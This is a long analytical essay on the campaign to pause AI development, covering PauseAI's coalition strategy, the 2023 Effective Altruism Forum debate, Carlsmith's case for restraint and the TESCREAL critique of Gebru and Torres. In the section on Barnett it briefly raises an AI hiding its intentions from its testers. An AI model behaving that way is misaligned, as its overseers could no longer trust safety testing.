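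Greg Colbourn, who favours a pause, replied that the coalition was focused on pausing AI, which would help all "anti-AI causes". Jacobine answered that no single rule would serve everyone. A limit on the very largest models would hardly help the artists, because today's image generators would keep running, and a ban on image generators would do almost nothing to prevent extinction and might make it more likely.

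Jacobine was right about people who have already been harmed, because a pause would not bring back an illustrator's lost commissions. But many people on Elmore's list also feared what would come next. An actor whose digital copy is still slightly unconvincing would gain if the technology stopped improving, as would an office worker whose job AI can't quite do yet. Most of Elmore's allies would therefore get something from a pause, but her claim that the demand suits everyone without conflict is too strong.

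Copyright is a harder case, because PauseAI had added a ban on training with copyrighted material to its proposal a month before this discussion. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of copyrighted writing, so the ban would affect frontier systems as well as image generators. Jacobine thought it would still fail to stop the big companies, which were already negotiating licences, while media companies such as Adobe and Disney were building their own AI. The groups that could not afford licences would be small ones like EleutherAI, an independent research group with links to effective altruism that relied on open datasets. If Jacobine was right, a rule meant to slow the leading companies would mainly remove their smaller competitors and critics. That depends on what licences cost, and in 2024 the courts were still deciding whether companies needed them.

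Yanni Kyriacos offered some evidence for working with artists. He had met the head of an Australian association of voice actors, and they agreed on many things, including the need for a government AI safety institute. One friendly meeting is weak evidence, but it shows that an artists' representative may want more than payment. Kyriacos also pointed out that the public favoured slowing AI down. A user called gw replied that wanting to slow AI down was not the same as wanting to do so because of existential risk.

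Another critic, Marcus Abramovitch, preferred narrower rules, such as registers of advanced models and chips, compulsory safety testing and better security. A user called Jason doubted that anyone outside the safety field would campaign for those. He also argued that if the allies Jacobine worried about were strong enough to pull a joint campaign towards image generators, the safety researchers were probably too weak to win anything alone and might do better with a coalition that slowed AI generally. Jason admitted that slower progress might deprive him of a cancer treatment in 25 to 35 years. He thought a campaign would need broad popular support because people would have to accept losses like that.

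This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the alternative to a coalition is a well-designed law. It is weaker against Jacobine's fear that the coalition could win a harmful law, which would be a worse outcome than a small group winning nothing.

Barnett objected to the pause itself, regardless of who supported it. He would reject a five-year delay that reduced existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, because it would also delay cures and economic growth. A reduction of ten points might persuade him to campaign for PauseAI, but he thought a reduction that large was implausible. Colbourn and Søren Elverlin both thought it was realistic.

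Whether a pause would save lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so by a rough calculation a five-year delay would lead to at most 300 million more deaths, and only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the first day. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives on average, while reducing it by 0.001 points would save 80,000. The lives lost and saved are equal at a little under four points, even without counting future generations. On these generous assumptions about AI, two people who love technology and want to save lives can disagree about a pause simply because one expects it to reduce the risk by two points and the other by ten.

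At least one organiser at PauseAI Global later became less keen on recruiting people who were worried about harms other than extinction. The organiser had first thought these supporters would gradually start to worry about extinction too, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But they were harder to recruit than expected, and after about a year of reflection the organiser decided that extinction should be at the centre of everything the group did. The protest at DeepMind's office in June 2025 followed that approach. Its immediate complaint was that the company had broken its safety commitments, but the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

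## The 2023 dispute over whether a pause would spread or become permanent

In September 2023, around the time of Elmore's first protest in San Francisco, the Effective Altruism Forum held a written debate on whether to campaign for a pause. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised it and announced a 16 September launch in *Debate series*. Alexander (2023) summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*, reporting that all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but none would defend the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, which many of them had signed.

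Elmore argued for campaigning in public, because people in most Western countries already disliked AI and wanted to stop it. Two other participants considered what governments would do if such a campaign succeeded. Matthew Barnett feared that nobody could end a pause, and Nora Belrose feared that AI development would continue in places the pause didn't cover.

### Barnett's indefinite pause

Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would restrict advanced AI indefinitely and delay its spread by more than ten years. He thought this could happen in three ways. Governments might pass an open-ended ban, as many have done with human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary ban. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could afford to comply, which he thought had happened to American nuclear power.

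Barnett expected a temporary pause to be extended by default because the condition for lifting it would be hard to meet. PauseAI wants to wait until people know how to build provably safe systems. But if an AI might hide its intentions from its testers, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. He doubted that companies could meet a strict standard of proof within decades.

His historical evidence is mixed. Biologists soon ended their 1974 moratorium on splicing DNA, and the American government eventually lifted its 2014 pause on research that makes germs more dangerous. But a 1958 halt to nuclear tests led to the treaty of 1963, and bans on human cloning have stayed in place. Many supporters of those two bans never wanted the activity to resume, so the cases don't show that anyone took over a temporary measure to make it permanent. Germany's three-month moratorium after the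 Fukushima accident looks more like that, but it brought back a phase-out that an earlier government had already agreed.

The 1974 case is the encouraging one for pause supporters. Biologists imposed that halt on themselves, so the people judging whether the work was safe also wanted to resume it. A broad coalition to pause AI would include many people who don't want AI development to resume.

Barnett also argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. As training became cheaper, the agreement would have to bind more and more people, and any country that broke it might become enormously rich.

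### Belrose's realistic pause

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, asked readers to distinguish the pause they would design from the one existing governments would adopt. She expected the actual pause to cover only some countries and exclude computer hardware. Research would then move abroad or underground, and companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. Safety researchers might need official permission for their experiments. Deciding when to lift the pause would become a culture war, and the public would not understand the arguments on either side.

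Belrose's most specific worry was about hardware. The computing power that a given sum buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the pause suddenly could therefore cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, and she thought nearly all the catastrophic risk came from such jumps. However, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found only one technology that grew faster after an outside force had paused it.

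A campaigner can answer Belrose by including hardware in the ban, which PauseAI later suggested considering. This would make the pause safer to lift, but also broader, because hardware controls affect far more than frontier AI.

Belrose also predicted that countries inside the pause would come under pressure to end it as rivals caught up, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's prediction. Both predictions can be reasons to oppose a pause, since nobody knows in advance which way it would fail, but they require different safeguards. For example, a fixed expiry date would help with the problem Barnett predicted but worsen the one Belrose predicted.

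### How a restriction could widen and then stay

Nobody in the debate described the whole process by which a narrow pause might become a broad and lasting one. It can be pieced together from what several participants feared:

1. The public becomes afraid of AI in general. Few voters distinguish a frontier training run from an image generator, and a coalition whose members object to different systems has little reason to teach them.
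2. Politicians write broad rules. A limit on the very largest models does little for most of the allies, and companies find ways around it, so legislators extend it to more systems.
3. An agency enforces the rules. Its officials will be blamed if they approve something that does harm, but hardly anyone will notice a cure that their caution delayed.
4. Other groups start to depend on the rules. Barnett expected support from workers who feared for their jobs and from people who simply preferred things as they were.
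5. Nobody organised asks for the rules to end. The people who would benefit most from a medicine that doesn't exist yet can't form a lobby, because they don't know who they are.

*Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) illustrates the fourth step well with a comparison to housing. People who block new housing rarely say they oppose it, but they want homes that are affordable, appeal to existing residents and don't harm birds. Each condition sounds reasonable, but a builder may be unable to meet all of them. A coalition could restrict AI in the same way, through separate conditions on copyright, jobs and electricity, without any member having to admit wanting a permanent ban.

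On the third step, Alexander wrote that regulation errs in a predictable direction, usually preventing bad things but also preventing good ones. Someone who fears extinction might accept that trade. His first example was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped anyone building a nuclear plant in America between 1975 and 2023. That is an exaggeration, since according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, builders finished one reactor in 2016 that they had started in 1973, and started another in 2013. Weak demand had also ended most orders before the rules tightened. His other example, San Francisco's housing regulators, fits the argument better.

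The fifth step seems the least likely for AI. The companies, their investors and many of their customers would want a pause lifted, and so would officials who worried about China. Such a lobby can still lose, as the seed companies did in Europe, and some people who fear extinction might not join it. In *Pausing AI is progress*, a supporter of a pause criticises others who would resume "progress as usual" once they were confident that AI wouldn't kill everyone.

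### Bostrom's fear of overshooting

Nick Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to make the danger of superintelligence a respectable subject. In an interview that UnHerd (2023) published on 10 November, he said he had begun to worry that concern about AI might go too far. He thought AI was unlikely to become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it, though less unlikely than a year before. The result might be a "permafrost" in which nobody ever developed advanced AI.

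Nick Bostrom told UnHerd that a permanent pause would be tragic, because he believed every path to a really great future went through superintelligence. He also wanted AI fairly early because he thought synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and AI might each kill everyone. If AI came first and went well, it could help with the other two, but if it came last, humanity would have to survive all three in turn. Bostrom admitted that the real choice was more complicated, since people need time to prepare for AI.

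In the same interview he said that there should still be slightly more concern about AI than there was. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They're Going Too Far* mentioned this, but few people who saw only the headline would have guessed it. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* points out that he had spent the first 80 per cent of the interview on existential risk.

Bostrom offered no evidence that a stigma was forming beyond the change in public debate that year and the remark that people "like to move in herds". His worry is still relevant to a pause coalition, because allies who dislike all AI would have no reason to stop a stigma from spreading once it had helped the campaign.

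In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore was baffled that more than one person had told her they feared a successful pause might mean nobody ever built AGI. She thought that very unlikely unless some other catastrophe set civilisation back. Some of these people had earlier talked about human extinction as only a matter of time.

### Decades of restriction without a police state

Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. When he adjusted an online forecasting tool to starve AI developers of computing power, he could only delay its predicted singularity from 2040 to 2070.

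But he was not quite sure that a pause would have to end. He thought people a century ago would have said that only a very competent police state could stop Californians from building houses, yet officials had more or less done it by making building tedious. Barnett replied that the comparison failed because a housing ban can have exceptions, while banning AI in America achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland.

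Barnett's reply is right about a ban that is supposed to prevent extinction, but it is less reassuring about useful AI. Tiresome rules could keep medical and commercial systems away from most people for decades while a determined government continued the dangerous research, which might be the worst outcome for a pro-technology campaigner.

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' essay, thought that long restrictions were quite possible and not especially terrible. He imagined telling someone in 1978 that no new American nuclear plant would be started and finished until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war or an Orwellian government. Instead, one industry stalled while the rest of the economy kept growing. Like Grace, Heninger listed other technologies that people had held back through ordinary institutions, and he added vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

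He argued that innovation tends to depend on a few places with money, skilled people and reliable law, so a country that ignores international rules can't easily take the lead in technology. He also expected algorithms to improve more slowly during a long pause, because investors and researchers would go elsewhere. He conceded that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that anyone can copy a finished system. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

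Successful bans on frightening technologies had taken a concerted effort, so Heninger did not think they happen by default. Most of his examples had lasted about fifty years, which gave him some evidence about a hundred-year pause but very little about a thousand-year one. For a restriction to last that long, each generation would have to persuade the next to keep it, and he doubted that a police state would be better at this than a regulator.

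In his essay, Heninger also replied that Alexander was far too gloomy about a world without AI. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI there was more than a 50 per cent chance of people ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Heninger cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the same period was about one in thirty.

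If Heninger is right, a pause would not require tyranny, but Barnett's prediction that it could last for decades becomes more plausible. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* thought a fifty-year ban might itself be a dystopia, since the commenter and most of their loved ones would die of old age before it ended.

### An invented trade-off

Whether fifty years is a long delay depends on whose lives count. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies within reach. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, but extinction loses all of them, and the galaxies will last for billions of years. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

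People sometimes remember only the first half of Bostrom's argument. Elmore had met people who opposed a pause because each day of waiting put more galaxies out of reach forever, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. Barnett objected to the assumptions that value grows in proportion to the resources people have, that future people can replace present ones without moral loss, and that a long delay would not make the eventual civilisation any worse.

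Suppose that admitting anti-technology allies to a pause coalition raises the chance of averting extinction by two percentage points and the chance of a 20-year halt to useful AI by five points. Both figures are invented for illustration. The table adds two longer halts for comparison. Its last column uses the same figures and generous assumptions about AI as the earlier calculation for a five-year delay.

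| Length of the halt | Counting all future people | Counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Two points of the whole future gained, for an average delay of one year | 160 million lives saved, up to 60 million lost |
| 50 years | Two points gained, for an average delay of two and a half years | 160 million saved, up to 150 million lost |
| Permanent | Two points gained, up to five lost | 160 million saved, up to 400 million lost |

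With a 20-year halt, both ways of counting favour the broad coalition. Bostrom's reasoning favours it by a wide margin, since reducing the risk of extinction by two percentage points would justify a delay of over twenty million years. Counting only people now alive, the benefit is less than three times the loss from the delay, and there would be no net benefit if the allies reduced the risk by only three-quarters of a point.

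The extra thirty years of a 50-year halt make almost no difference to someone who counts all future people, but for someone who counts only people alive now, the gain and the loss are about equal. Assuming that AI would prevent every death makes the halt look worse than it probably would be, while leaving out the pain and poverty that AI might relieve makes it look better.

If the halt is permanent, both views count against the coalition, provided that a future without advanced AI would be worth almost nothing compared with the one Bostrom hopes for, which Heninger would dispute. So a transhumanist who thinks in billions of years can be relaxed about a long pause but should worry a lot about a permanent one. On the future-people view, the gain disappears if two in five of the extra halts never end.

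### If AI becomes most of technology

PauseAI describes its members as techno-optimists with one exception, which implies that the exception is small. Some opponents of a pause have since argued that the exception will keep growing. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then be responsible for nearly all new technology, and pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

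This is a better objection than the usual complaint about Luddites. It means that even a perfectly narrow ban could sacrifice a great deal of progress, with or without anti-technology allies. How much depends on what could continue under the ban. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that people could keep existing AI tools and continue finding uses for them, and that medical research could continue without superintelligence. That seems more plausible for a ban on training new frontier models than for a limit on the supply of chips, because companies also need chips to train robots.

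The comparison with electricity also leaves out the reason for the pause, which is the risk that AI could kill everyone. Nobody in 1880 had a serious argument that electricity would do that, and the growth models can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to do it.

The same opponents also question whether AI's risks are unique. Farming destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures, whose members must have felt that the world was ending, yet humanity went on. They argue that artificial minds might likewise carry on a valuable civilisation even if humans no longer dominated it. But a person can accept that artificial minds would matter and still object strongly to being killed by them. This disagreement also differs from most of the 2023 debate. According to Alexander, one participant, David Manheim, concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions, not their values.

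### Carlsmith's case for brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, has since tried to defend restraint without playing down these dangers. He wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down if stronger evidence shows they must, and he calls developing this ability "building the brakes". He thinks people who reject this but admit that AI might kill everyone are in effect planning to die in the scenarios where only a slowdown would save them.

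He disagrees that countries would always have to be forced to comply. In one of his examples, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you may well prefer to hold back too. As in Grace's model, this works only if both governments believe in the danger.

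Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a single country, though still fairly pessimistic. He would ask AI companies for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and have an independent body check them. He accepts that people can think regulators are already too strict in those industries. A pro-technology campaigner could therefore want cheaper reactors and still want AI companies to meet a nuclear regulator's standards, because no reactor could kill everyone.

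International restraint worries him more because it tends to concentrate power over AI in a few hands and could give authoritarian governments an advantage. A clumsy attempt might also cause a backlash without making anyone safer. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht considers such a backlash likely and expects failed pause campaigns to leave AI politics in a much worse state.

Carlsmith thinks a system of restraint should probably leave room for safety research and include a way to approve AI development again. He also accepts that restraint could eventually do more harm than good while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains. Lifting restraint at that point would avoid Barnett's problem of waiting for a proof that never comes, but it would be harder for a coalition to support. Safety researchers would have to back restarting AI development before they felt safe, and many of their allies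 would not want it restarted at all.

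## The TESCREAL critique and relations with AI ethics activists

AI ethics activists had been trying to restrain AI companies for years before the Future of Life Institute proposed a pause in March 2023, and many would have welcomed an end to the race for larger models. But some of the best known refused to support the proposal because they distrusted the people making it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later developed this distrust into a theory about the origins of both the race and the warnings about AI.

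### Why DAIR rejected the pause letter

The Institute's letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. They replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including a system for telling synthetic media from real, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

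They listed three kinds of harm that AI was already doing: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread prejudice and made information less trustworthy, and a few people were gaining too much power. They said the letter addressed none of these, which isn't quite fair. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, and its proposal to label synthetic media was a response to the second harm.

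Their other objections are harder to answer. They thought that describing AI systems as "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to trust ChatGPT too much and shifted responsibility from the companies to the software. They wanted a say in what happened next for the people AI affected most, such as immigrants facing automated border checks, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produced. They did not want technology executives, or academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money, to make the decisions.

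They also denied that AI development was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". A six-month pause would slow development but leave the same companies to choose its direction. DAIR wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them responsible for what their products did. Such laws would have applied to GPT-4, which the pause would have left running. Refusing to sign the letter was therefore consistent with wanting to restrain the companies.

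Mitchell also complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a gap that PauseAI later tried to fill with numerical limits. Her other objection, which no definition of a frontier model could answer, was that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

DAIR's authors had a further reason to distance themselves from the Future of Life Institute. They described it as broadly in favour of a future in which people become enhanced "posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They considered this vision dangerous in itself, whatever the Institute wanted to do about GPT-5.

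### The seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres coined a name for this vision in 2023, while Torres was editing a series of articles about modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*. TESCREAL has eight letters but covers seven ideologies, in roughly the order in which they appeared. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains each of them from the pair's later paper:

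- T is for transhumanism, the oldest of the seven.
- E is for extropianism, the libertarian version of it that Max More's circle developed.
- S is for singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming. Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045.
- C is for cosmism, in a modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010. He imagines uploaded minds and sentient machines spreading through the universe and re-engineering it.
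- R is for rationalism, which here means the LessWrong community and its efforts to improve human reasoning, not the older philosophical doctrine.
- EA is for effective altruism, which started organising in Oxford in 2011 and at first concentrated on global poverty.
- L is for longtermism, the view that improving the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today, because so many people could live in it.

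Some of the TESCREAL ideologies are predictions, some are moral views, and rationalism is mainly a method. A person can hold one and reject the others. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy mosquito nets is an effective altruist, but may find mind uploading absurd.

The list is still a fairly accurate description of a social circle. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each been involved with most of these movements. Cosmism fits worst, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he was supposedly great friends with cosmists but had never met one.

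### The claimed descent from eugenics

In April 2024, Gebru and Torres published their full argument, "The TESCREAL bundle", in a special issue on AI and power of the online journal First Monday. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors believed the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could say in mainstream publications.

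The argument begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging supposedly fit people to have children and preventing others from having them. California sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to change people within a single generation, and its supporters talked about personal choice instead of state control.

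According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres argue that the other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share its communities, and that all seven therefore descend from eugenics.

They also argue that the old prejudices survived. They cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and a former effective altruist's account of an internal scoring scheme that deducted points from a candidate with an average IQ. They regard the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, as scientific racism, and point to support for him within these communities.

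An activist who has spent years fighting racial bias in software has good reason to be put off by this. But Gebru and Torres chose these cases, so the examples can't show how common such attitudes are now among the thousands of people the label covers. Transhumanists would add that sterilisation was wrong because the state forced it on people, and that a couple who freely choose to avoid passing on a disease are doing something very different. Critics reply that parents choose under social pressure, and that many free choices could still produce a society with less room for disabled people. This dispute is serious, but it is about genetic enhancement and doesn't depend on the idea of superintelligence.

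The origins of an idea are also very weak evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which pollsters use without practising eugenics. Julian Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society likewise has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### The charge of guilt by association

James Hughes, the transhumanist who had called opponents of biotechnology "bioLuddites", and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL label from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", an essay for Hughes's Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They accused critics of inventing a "toxic, reactionary bundle" and attributing it to a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They thought the label lumped together philosophies that contradict each other, and called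 it an excuse for "lazy scholarship and bad arguments".

Hughes and Sennesh want the left to have its own picture of the future, and they don't defend Silicon Valley's. They made this case again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*, where they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. A socialist could want longer lives and less work as much as any Extropian does, and object only to billionaires owning the machines. Hughes is himself a transhumanist, and his politics are far from Max More's.

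In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the effective altruist magazine Asterisk, Brennan also doubts that the label is informative. Brennan argues that Torres treats separate philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. For example, Torres criticises Yudkowsky for arguing that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get specks of dust in their eyes. Moral philosophers of every school use repugnant cases like this to test their principles, so Brennan suspects that Torres really objects to a style of philosophy.

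Calling the TESCREAL critique a conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres describe public writings, friendships and donations, and they acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold TESCREAL views. Their claim that a small network of like-minded people had a lot of influence does not depend on a secret plan. The charge of guilt by association is fairer, at least when critics use the TESCREAL label to dismiss a warning about AI without discussing it.

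TESCREAL is also a poor description of the people who want a pause. The actors, illustrators and diplomats who joined PauseAI US had no particular connection with any of the seven ideologies. Holly Elmore shares the principles of effective altruism, but most people at a march probably have no opinion about digital minds in the far future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A comment on its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, lists Bill McKibben among the signatories. McKibben, an environmental campaigner, had written a book, *Enough*, against using technology to enhance human beings.

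### One ideology behind the race and the warnings

Gebru and Torres also claim that the same ideologies produced both the warnings about AGI and the race to build it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to the same origins. Both groups expect a machine with godlike power. The boosters believe it will create a paradise, while the doomers believe it will do so only if its builders get it right and will otherwise kill everyone. Gebru and Torres call these beliefs two sides of the same coin because both give people a reason to build the machine, either to create the paradise or to make sure that careful people build it before careless ones do.

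The history of the companies supports a good deal of this, since people who feared superintelligence helped pay for the attempt to build it. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. He also invested in DeepMind after its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him following the 2010 Singularity Summit. Jaan Tallinn, another funder of work on existential risk, was an early backer of DeepMind too. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Most of Anthropic's early money came from effective altruists, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Globaia lists these payments from the paper.

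Ideology explains the start of the race better than its continuation. When DeepMind began, few ordinary investors would have paid for AGI research, so it mattered that some rich people believed in it. AI companies have since raised enormous sums from investors who mostly want a return. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AGI as central to how the companies sell themselves to investors, and DAIR's own 2023 statement blamed "the profit motive". A purely commercial race would continue even if every longtermist changed their mind.

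The claim that boosters and doomers want the same future also needs qualifying. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, Torres compares effective altruists with effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and concludes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". This is roughly right for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who both still hope for a safe superintelligence.

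People who agree about the far future can still want opposite laws now. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and accelerationist, has called himself a TESCREAList. As Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains, he argues in effect that anyone who slows AI down is responsible for deaths in future generations. A government can't satisfy both him and PauseAI, and an illustrator deciding which march to join has little reason to treat them as the same.

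Gebru and Torres are more persuasive when they write that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products. A company that warns about extinction while training a larger model should have to explain itself. A campaigner outside the company's office who asks it to stop is in a different position, because she is demanding more accountability from it.

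### Well-scoped systems as an alternative

Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build an "everything system", even a safer AGI, and to make "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Their argument comes from ordinary engineering, where people have to know what a product is for before they can test it. An engineer can test a bridge for the loads it will carry and the winds it will face. If a company says its product can do any task for anyone, nobody can list the conditions in which it has to work, so nobody can design a proper test.

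One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 for tasks such as summarising papers and solving mathematical problems. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Another is Lesan AI, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages. Its investors lost interest because they assumed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

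*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the argument about eugenics. It recommends that researchers choose specific goals, accept that several approaches may be worthwhile, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction now make a similar proposal. They want powerful AI tools, but no systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

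This is the closest the two groups come to a shared programme, but their proposals still differ in what they would restrict. Gebru and Torres were advising researchers, so the table compares what would probably happen if a government made their advice a rule with the pause that PauseAI has proposed.

| System | PauseAI's pause | A rule that systems must be well-scoped |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for cancer in scans | Allowed | Allowed once it passes tests for that job |
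| A translator for a few languages | Allowed | Allowed once it passes tests for those languages |
| An existing general chatbot | Keeps running | Not allowed in its present form |
| A larger general model | Not allowed until its developer can guarantee safety | Not allowed |
| A narrow system that designs new toxins | Exempt as a narrow system | Allowed unless another law forbids it |

The rule about scope would restrict the chatbots people already use much more. A pro-technology campaigner worried about over-breadth would have to oppose it, or at least ask for a version that lets companies test general models for one use at a time. An ethics activist could answer that PauseAI would not restrict the systems that are doing harm now. The last row is a problem for both proposals, because a system can be narrow, well tested and very dangerous.

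The argument about testing doesn't depend on Gebru and Torres's claims about ideology. It also supports a pause, because if nobody can design adequate tests for a general system, nobody can yet give the safety guarantee that PauseAI demands. Companies can test a model for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but passing those tests can't show that the companies thought of every danger.

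### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

DAIR wrote that it was dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Some advocates have made the charge of distraction easy to believe. According to Globaia, when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone was extinct, the other issues would "cease to even matter".

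Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", appeared in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its current effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different risks.

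Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. The sample was large enough that the study would very likely have detected a substantial drop in concern about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about politics, because reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and because a parliament's time is limited. A committee with time for only one issue has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software, even if voters worry about both.

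Talk of extinction has reached policymakers. The president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. A year later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about extinction, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such warnings, mentions both events. The events show that these advocates had access to people in power, but not that anyone lost protection as a result. To show such a loss, a critic would need a case in which officials dropped or weakened a rule on present harms because they were busy with extinction.

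If people care most about immediate harms, as the experiments suggest, PauseAI's focus on extinction puts the less popular worry first. The group may have good reasons for this, including honesty about what its leaders fear.

### Torres, Stop AI and the position in 2026

The two groups were never completely separate, and Torres has belonged to both. For about the first decade of their career, Torres was a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute. By Torres's account, the Institute pushed them out and deleted their articles after they turned against techno-optimism and argued for ideas such as a moratorium on AI development. A few years later, the Institute published a letter calling for a moratorium.

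By November 2025 Torres was one of the most prominent supporters of Stop AI, the civil disobedience group. According to Transformer, Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photograph in one of its T-shirts. Stop AI wanted to stop AGI altogether and was hostile to much of the safety movement. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's oversight trust a murderer. The group also criticised Yudkowsky. Torres could therefore campaign against AGI there without reconciling with the people Torres had criticised.

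That November, Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices. Stop AI and Torres denounced him, and PauseAI US said that it had never worked with the group. Earlier in the year, Torres had warned that effective altruists might use force to prevent AGI, and had mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. The alleged threat instead came from a member of Stop AI, which Torres supported. One man's behaviour is poor evidence about any philosophy, but a campaign that tells people everyone may soon die has to plan for a few who take that as a reason for violence, whether or not any of its members are transhumanists.

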